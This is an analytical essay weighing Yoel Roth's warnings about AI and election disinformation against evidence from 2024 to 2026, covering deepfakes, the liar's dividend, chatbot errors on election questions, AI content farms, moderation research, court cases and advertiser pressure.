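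Quick exposure also helps less when a fake appears late, because a correction may have little time to spread before the vote. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording suggesting that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral. A pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay attribute the result and the recording's popularity to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling. They describe the recording's effect as unclear, so the case doesn't establish that a deepfake changed the election.

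### The liar's dividend

Roth told the Swarthmore College audience that the liar's dividend was what "keeps me up at night". He said it would remain a danger even if nobody ever made another deepfake, because people would still wonder what was fake.

Roth's example was the Access Hollywood tape, which emerged a month before the 2016 election and recorded Trump boasting of groping women. Roth asked whether people would now dismiss it as a forgery. He was at least as worried that voters would decide nobody can tell what is real and lose interest in the question.

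The tape is an awkward example because Trump admitted at the time that he had said the words, apologised, and still won the election. Calling the tape a fake might have spared him some bad headlines, but he did not need to do so to win.

Experiments give the idea some support. Simon and Altay cite one study as limited evidence that politicians can benefit from crying "fake". In a small German experiment, people who saw a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But they saw only one short video, and nobody checked whether the doubt lasted. A pooled analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This suggests that Roth was right to worry more about disbelief than about gullibility, although it does not show that AI caused the disbelief.

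There were real cases too. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast mentioned a New York Times analysis of posts about the war in Gaza, which found people dismissing real images of casualties as fakes and basing arguments on that claim. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had inflated the size of Kamala Harris's crowds. Motyl and Gurley use this case in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* to suggest that accusations of AI trickery had become more prominent than the trickery itself. Dismissing evidence of a rival's popularity is a little different from escaping a scandal, and everyone who had attended the rallies could contradict Trump. A private recording of two people would be much harder to defend as genuine.

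Simon and Altay doubt that blaming AI adds much to a plain lie. Loyal supporters tend to accept a denial whatever the excuse, and journalists can check a recording against other footage and witnesses' accounts. They found little evidence that generative AI had led to widespread doubt about all information. The dividend Roth feared exists, and politicians tried to exploit it in 2024, but nobody has shown that it decided any outcome.

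### Data voids

Roth's concern about data voids began with the decline of local news. American elections involve many local disputes, and he thought local media were weaker than ever and could not fill the gaps. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that AI would be "great at filling that void". It would do so quickly and in convincing prose, because a chatbot can answer fluently with or without good information.

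He was right that chatbots would make mistakes. In February 2024 the news outlet Proof News and researchers in Princeton put questions about the American election to five AI models. According to Simon and Altay, the testers judged the answers "often inaccurate, misleading, and even downright harmful". Tests of three chatbots before the European Parliament elections had similar results, and chatbots did somewhat better in a test before the British general election. Late in the American campaign Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering election questions, but Perplexity, a competitor, kept answering them. The tests measured errors on election questions in general, so they do not show whether errors were worse where reliable information was scarce, as Roth's argument implies.

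Few people relied on chatbots' answers at the time. In a six-country survey in 2024, 5 percent of respondents said they had used generative AI to get the latest news. That February, only 12 percent of Americans had at least some trust in what ChatGPT told them about the election. In a 2025 survey of 46 countries and territories, 7 percent used generative AI for news, so low use was already becoming less of a protection.

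Simon and Altay compare a chatbot's mistake with one by a friend or colleague, which people usually cope with. The comparison works for political opinions but poorly for a registration deadline, because a voter given the wrong date may be unable to vote. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence in a data void, but see no reason for it to outperform authentic content there. By definition, though, a data void contains little authentic content to compete with it.

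### From Macedonian teenagers to AI content farms

Although Roth was worried, he insisted that "these aren't new dynamics". In 2016, teenagers in Macedonia had made money by publishing pro-Trump articles on fake websites. He said they might now have ChatGPT write the articles, but they had managed without it before, and the profit motive was the same.

An unusually direct test of AI's effect on propaganda comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a slant. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one explaining that the article favoured Trump and portrayed Biden negatively. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the switch.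 Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the old ones, and the site seemed equally credible.

DC Weekly's backers wanted influence rather than the advertising money the Macedonians sought, but they used the method Roth described, and AI made it more productive. The site's most successful stories, such as a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, were carefully invented. The rewritten news mainly made the outlet look genuine. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes at the site in the same month, and they measured how much it published, which is weak evidence of how many people read it.

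Kat Duffy, the podcast's other guest, emphasized cost more than Roth did. She said that disinformation which once took a government's resources would soon come from a $1.99 app. Kapoor and Narayanan tested that argument on all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including one in which a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

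That is cheap for one video, but a thousand videos at $300 each would cost $300,000, so AI could still matter to anyone who wants many videos. They answer that distribution is the bottleneck, since AI makes content cheaper to produce but doesn't reduce the cost of spreading it. They also acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023.

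Either total is tiny beside the workload Roth had imagined for 70 elections, though he had counted cheap fakes too, and those were common enough. In the United States the News Literacy Project, an education group, found them seven times as often as AI content. Simon and Altay collected several estimates of how much misleading or viral material involved AI:

| Where | What was counted | Share involving AI |
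|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | The News Literacy Project's examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers had rated | Under 1% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. All these counts include only cases where somebody recognised the AI. People may recognise a cloned voice, but they usually can't tell that an article like DC Weekly's was written by AI, so the counts measure deepfakes better than written propaganda. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections, but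 not subtler ones.

Roth's expectation of continuity therefore held up best, and his warning of a "recipe for disaster" worst, at least as far as AI was concerned. Much of the case against alarm about AI resembles his own argument. Motyl and Gurley also see AI as worsening old problems, and they blame social media companies for dismissing the people who would have limited the spread of harmful posts.

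Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with that diagnosis as well. They think misinformation succeeds because people look for claims that suit what they already believe, so a larger supply mostly competes for the same readers. This explains partisan rumours well, but not the falsehoods Roth most wanted platforms to stop, such as wrong polling dates, which people don't look for.

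## What Roth wanted platforms, governments and the public to do

Roth wanted platforms to employ specialists who could spot false claims about the date of a vote and find out who was spreading them. He wanted governments to share what they knew about foreign operations without dictating what companies removed. He also wanted the public to impose consequences on companies that neglected this work. He made most of these proposals between January 2023 and January 2024.

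### Specialists and shared tools

In autumn 2023 Roth told Benson that election work takes technical skill and knowledge of what particular governments are trying to do. He said a company couldn't outsource it or give it to random new employees, and he doubted that Twitter could replace its team even if it wanted to. That doubt seems too strong, since by his own account the industry had invented these methods in about five years. A company could presumably rebuild a team, though not in time for an election a year away.

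Some of these specialists would trace coordinated manipulation and shut down the accounts behind it. Others would respond to individual claims with prebunks and fact-checks, and remove posts that were likely to cause harm. Roth wanted labels to correct the claim itself, which Facebook's labels in 2020 had not done. For example, a useful label on his imagined post about immigration patrols in Maricopa County would say that no patrols were planned.

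He later turned to platforms too small to hire such a team. In *Online Safety and the “Great Decentralization”*, published less than three weeks before the US election, Lai and Roth (2024) examined networks such as Mastodon, where thousands of independently run servers exchange posts. Each administrator sees only their own server's logs, so a campaign spread across fifty servers may look harmless to every administrator. Lai and Roth's example was pravda.me, a server hosted in St Petersburg with more than 17,000 active users in 2023. It mostly carried automated links to Russian news sites, which clusters of apparently fake accounts shared with one another and hardly anyone else seemed to read.

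Lai and Roth proposed a common hub with pooled data and paid analysts, and they asked large companies to release their moderation tools for free. This is probably Roth's most practical proposal, but it needs steady funding. Volunteers were building most existing tools at their own expense or on short-term grants.

### Proof that an intervention works

Roth complained at Swarthmore College that platforms were not offering "testable, provable, effective interventions". He had already helped to describe what such proof would involve. Green, Gully and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Princeton University with Roth among its six authors, argued that a good measure of success has three properties:

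- It is feasible: a company can compute it, legally and technically, and it suits the product and its users' expectations.
- It is meaningful: it shows that a change to the platform changed what users think or do.
- It is replicable: repeated tests on the same kind of users give consistent results.

The labels a company applies are easy to count and recount, but the count fails the second test because it doesn't measure whether anyone believed them.

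The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which companies call A/B tests. In these trials, a random selection of users sees a label, so any later difference between the groups should be due to the label. In one such trial, people who first judged the accuracy of an unrelated headline became nearly three times as good at telling true covid headlines from false ones.

Trials are harder to run on a social network because users affect each other. Suppose people share ten false posts a month, and a warning cuts that to six among those who see it. If their friends in the comparison group then come across fewer false posts and share only eight, the trial will show a drop of two instead of the true four. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of connected users to one group or the other.

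Labels can also backfire. When a platform labels some false posts, readers may put more trust in the ones it missed, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false post by 15 percentage points and raises belief in each unlabelled false post by 3. For 100 false posts,

20 labelled: (20 × 15) − (80 × 3) = 300 − 240 = 60, a small gain;

10 labelled: (10 × 15) − (90 × 3) = 150 − 270 = −120, a loss.

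These numbers are invented, but they show how a label that works in a laboratory could do harm on a platform with too few staff to apply it widely.

Green and colleagues cited a review of 223 studies of countermeasures, only one of which tried to measure effects on behaviour offline. Companies can run the most realistic tests, but much of that work goes unpublished. Consent is another difficulty, because companies rely on terms of service that, by some surveys, more than 90 percent of users accept without reading. Election falsehoods are especially hard to test, because a proper trial needs a comparison group and no responsible company would let thousands of people see a false polling date uncorrected. The evidence is therefore likely to remain scarcest for the falsehoods Roth most wanted platforms to stop.

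Bateman and Jackson (2024) judged in *Countering disinformation key takeaways* that even the most-studied interventions are poorly understood and that progress will take decades. The evidence on prebunking is mixed. According to the review *What We Know and What We Don't Know About Combatting Misinformation*, some studies found that games teaching players to recognise manipulation work, while others found little or no lasting effect. If platforms had to prove that a measure worked before using it, they might have to drop prebunks, which Roth recommended. His demand makes more sense as a call to test measures while using them and to publish the results.

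### Whether AI can do the moderating

Roth told Benson in 2023, "You can't automate elections." Kat Duffy was more hopeful on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that December and wondered whether AI might soon check candidates' claims during a live debate. By January 2024 Roth had softened his view, but evidence on other languages and cultures was lacking, and he was not convinced that AI could follow nuance, such as the difference between how people talk to friends and to strangers.

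The evidence since then is mixed. Bloomberg published *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* in August 2025, though AI models have improved a great deal since. Tinder, one of Match Group's apps, reports better results. According to ZenML's *Scaling Trust and Safety Using LLMs at Tinder*, the company adapts open-source language models to detect particular violations, from spam to hate speech. It trains a small add-on for each violation without changing the underlying model, so one graphics chip can run many detectors at once. The summary describes high accuracy in real time, but it is a vendor's account and concerns dating messages.

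Roth's flat statement from 2023 no longer holds. A current language model can read a post in many languages, look up the official polling date and check whether the post gives it correctly. It is much less clear whether software can identify who runs a network of accounts, or determine whether a claim is true when officials haven't addressed it.

His own view has also moved. In *How AI Is Rewriting the Future of Trust and Safety* (Leong, 2026), a podcast from April, he said that automation would turn his profession into "auditors and overseers of automated decisions", who would also engineer fixes for the problems they found. *Yoel Roth on The Future of Trust & Safety*, a podcast from EqualAI, whose board he sits on, likewise summarises his approach as measured and supervised by people. He was discussing trust and safety in general, mainly using the example of dating apps, so he may not have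 changed his mind about elections.

Auditing would still take a lot of people. Suppose an automated system gets about 1 percent of its decisions wrong, and an auditor wants to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The random sample would need

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 9,500 decisions.

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes, so a language with a few million speakers needs about as many checks as English. Auditing 20 languages would require people who understand the local politics to check 190,000 decisions in total. Roth's earlier concern about languages other than English therefore applies to the auditors as much as to the AI.

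Leong's podcast also covered Roth's argument that scammers find it harder to get a new face than a new SIM card, which is part of the case for Tinder's Face Check. Face checks would presumably make troll farms harder to run too, but they would endanger dissidents who post anonymously, and Roth did not propose them for elections.

### Intelligence without coercion

Roth wanted platforms to have contact with government partly because of Russia's hack and leak in 2016. In his February 2023 testimony, he recalled that Congress had blamed platforms and law enforcement for failing to work together against it. He said the officials he later dealt with at the FBI and other agencies acted with integrity and respected the First Amendment. He also told Benson that contact was useful because spy agencies know far more than companies about hostile operations, and companies can shut down the accounts involved.

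In the same testimony, Roth also endorsed a bill by James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, to restrict how federal employees may press companies to moderate content. He told Benson that the White House's emails to Facebook were "a problem" that called for limits. As a safeguard, Twitter kept the employees who answered politicians' emails out of enforcement decisions, though Roth conceded that outsiders had no way of knowing this.

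Reason's *A Former Twitter Executive's Highly Selective Concern About 'Coercive Influences'* accused Roth of a double standard. In a September 2023 New York Times essay, Roth had treated hostile activists, television hosts and Musk as forms of coercion comparable to police visits in India. The libertarian magazine replied that criticism is protected speech. It also asked why Roth had ignored that month's federal appeals court ruling that the Biden White House had probably coerced platforms over covid posts. The Surgeon General, for instance, had accused companies of killing people while raising the prospect of "legal and regulatory measures".

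Reason was right about the essay. Calling a moderator a "hater" is very different from threatening an employee with prison, and an essay on government pressure should have mentioned the ruling. But Roth's wider record does not support the charge. He had endorsed Comer's bill seven months earlier, and he criticised the White House emails soon after Reason's article, though he hedged by saying coercion would be bad "if it was happening". He has also said more about Republicans, who had attacked him personally. An essay he wrote for Lawfare recounts testimony that the Trump White House asked Twitter in 2019 to remove a celebrity's vulgar insult to the president.

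Missouri v. Biden, the case Reason relied on, reached the Supreme Court as Murthy v. Missouri. On 26 June 2024 the Court threw out the lower courts' order by six votes to three, holding that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek it. According to Howe, in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, adds that the Court thought many of the trial judge's factual findings were clearly erroneous. This weakens Reason's evidence, but the majority did not decide whether officials had broken the law. The three dissenters thought they had, and the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes their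 phrase "blatantly unconstitutional".

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, for ten years from threatening five large platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' protected speech, and from directing moderation decisions about that speech. The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful. These terms support DiResta's view that the settlement is narrow and proves nothing about a "censorship regime", though she has a stake in the dispute. She used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the groups accused of passing on the government's wishes.

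The settlement follows Roth's principle that officials may inform but not threaten, but it does not bind the White House, whose emails had alarmed him, or the FBI, whose information he valued. Politics may have reduced such federal help more than the courts did. In letters to technology companies in March 2026, Warner (2026) described an "abrupt pullback in federal resources" before the midterms.

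### Transparency laws, Section 230 and Europe's rules

Roth mostly wanted laws that would open platforms to inspection. He told Congress he supported the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act. Both bills would have required platforms to give data to independent researchers and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce that requirement. Such data could have shown how many people saw false claims about voting in 2020 and 2024.

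Twitter's history shows why he wanted a legal duty rather than voluntary data sharing, which a new owner can end. In 2018 the company published archives of Russia's election interference, and it later set up a consortium to share data with hundreds of researchers. By January 2023 the consortium reportedly had no staff left.

He was warier of changing Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith decisions to remove it. Asked about repeal at Swarthmore, he said the law was complicated and had limits, but he defended the independence it gives companies. Governments can be the threat, he said, and in some countries social media is the only place people can organise against them. He conflated Section 230 with the First Amendment, which stops the US government from dictating moderation and would survive repeal. But without Section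 230, companies would face more lawsuits and might well remove lawful posts to be safe.

Roth feared that companies would treat the EU's Digital Services Act as a "box checking exercise", adding some election labels and considering the job done. The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the law over its paid blue ticks, its advertising library and its failure to give researchers data. Regulators can check all three fairly directly. Establishing that an election label changed anyone's mind is much harder, so his fear remains reasonable.

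| Law or bill | Roth's position | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Supported, February 2023 | Not passed; lapsed with the last Congress in January 2025 |
| Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act | Supported, February 2023 | Never passed |
| Comer's Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act | Supported, February 2023 | Passed the House in March 2023; lapsed in the Senate |
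| Section 230 | Defended, January 2024 | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Feared box-ticking, January 2024 | In force, with fines |

Roth was less specific about AI and did not say what AI rules for elections should contain. In December 2023 he urged citizens to demand that leaders avoid "knee-jerk, headline-driven" regulation and consult diverse experts, particularly the women of colour who had warned for years about discriminatory uses of AI. He thought wealthy Silicon Valley executives already had too much say.

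### The companies' pledge on election deepfakes

On 16 February 2024, about three weeks after Roth's Swarthmore talk, Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, X and others signed an accord in Munich setting their own rules on deceptive AI in elections. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* lists the accord's seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, response, evaluation, public awareness and resilience.

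Provenance means recording where a piece of media came from. A program can attach a signed record to an image, and later tampering will break the signature, but a screenshot won't include the record. A watermark hides a signal in the image or sound itself, where it is harder to remove. Either can show that a file came from a particular AI tool. A missing record or watermark proves little, since a forger can choose a tool that adds neither. Signed records on genuine footage may be more useful against the liar's dividend, because a campaign or news agency could show that a recording was authentic.

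Just Security criticised the accord's vagueness. Its signatories promised "reasonable precautions" without defining them. The accord covered impersonation and false voting information but not other AI-made falsehoods about candidates, and its commitments ran only through 2024. Roth does not appear to have commented publicly on the accord.

The accord's record is hard to judge. Warner wrote in March 2026 that malicious fakes had largely failed to affect the 2024 elections meaningfully, but that might have been true without any accord. He called such voluntary efforts imperfect, yet among the only meaningful protections available for the midterms. He asked companies for what he thought was missing, including visible watermarks, screening of uploads and a public database of election fakes that broke their rules. By October he was saying that the companies had failed. Determining whether the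 accord's measures had worked would take the kind of comparison with an untreated group that Green and colleagues described.

### Pressure through advertisers

Roth thought public outrage was the best tool ordinary people had, and that it worked best through advertisers. Large companies buy most of the advertising on big platforms, usually through agencies. In his example, a customer complains that a Procter & Gamble advertisement has appeared beside hate speech or misinformation, and the company tells Facebook to change its policies or lose its advertising. He admitted this route was "somewhat attenuated".

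Roth's evidence was the extra funding his team had received at Twitter. He did not say how much it was, and he dated the Stop Hate for Profit campaign to 2018 and 2019, although it began in 2020. He was well placed to know why his team got the money, but one team's budget does not show that voters were better protected.

X is a harder case for Roth's argument because advertisers have much less influence over an owner who is willing to lose money. Roth said the company's value had fallen from about $40 billion to about $12 billion, and joked that this showed why companies shouldn't fire their trust and safety teams. Yet X did not bring its election team back.

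Organised pressure has also become legally risky. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging an illegal boycott, and the federation closed its brand-safety programme within days. In June 2025 the FTC let two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they did not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. Individual clients could still choose where to advertise, so Roth's Procter & Gamble example remains lawful, but a complaint from a single advertiser is much easier to ignore than a coordinated one.

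Ratings that advertisers use to avoid unreliable sites have also come under attack. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative outlets, sued the State Department for supporting foreign work by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated them unreliable. NewsGuard said none of the department's money paid for its ratings of American media. As DiResta explains, the case settled in April 2026 before any court ruled on its merits. The settlement bars the department from funding or promoting tools meant to "demonetize" American outlets until January 2036, but advertisers may still buy the ratings.

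At Swarthmore, Roth suggested that individuals pause before reposting something or starting an argument and ask whether it would do any good. He was not convinced that democracy requires anyone to follow the news all the time. The trial with covid headlines gives some support for pausing, though its participants had a researcher to prompt them.
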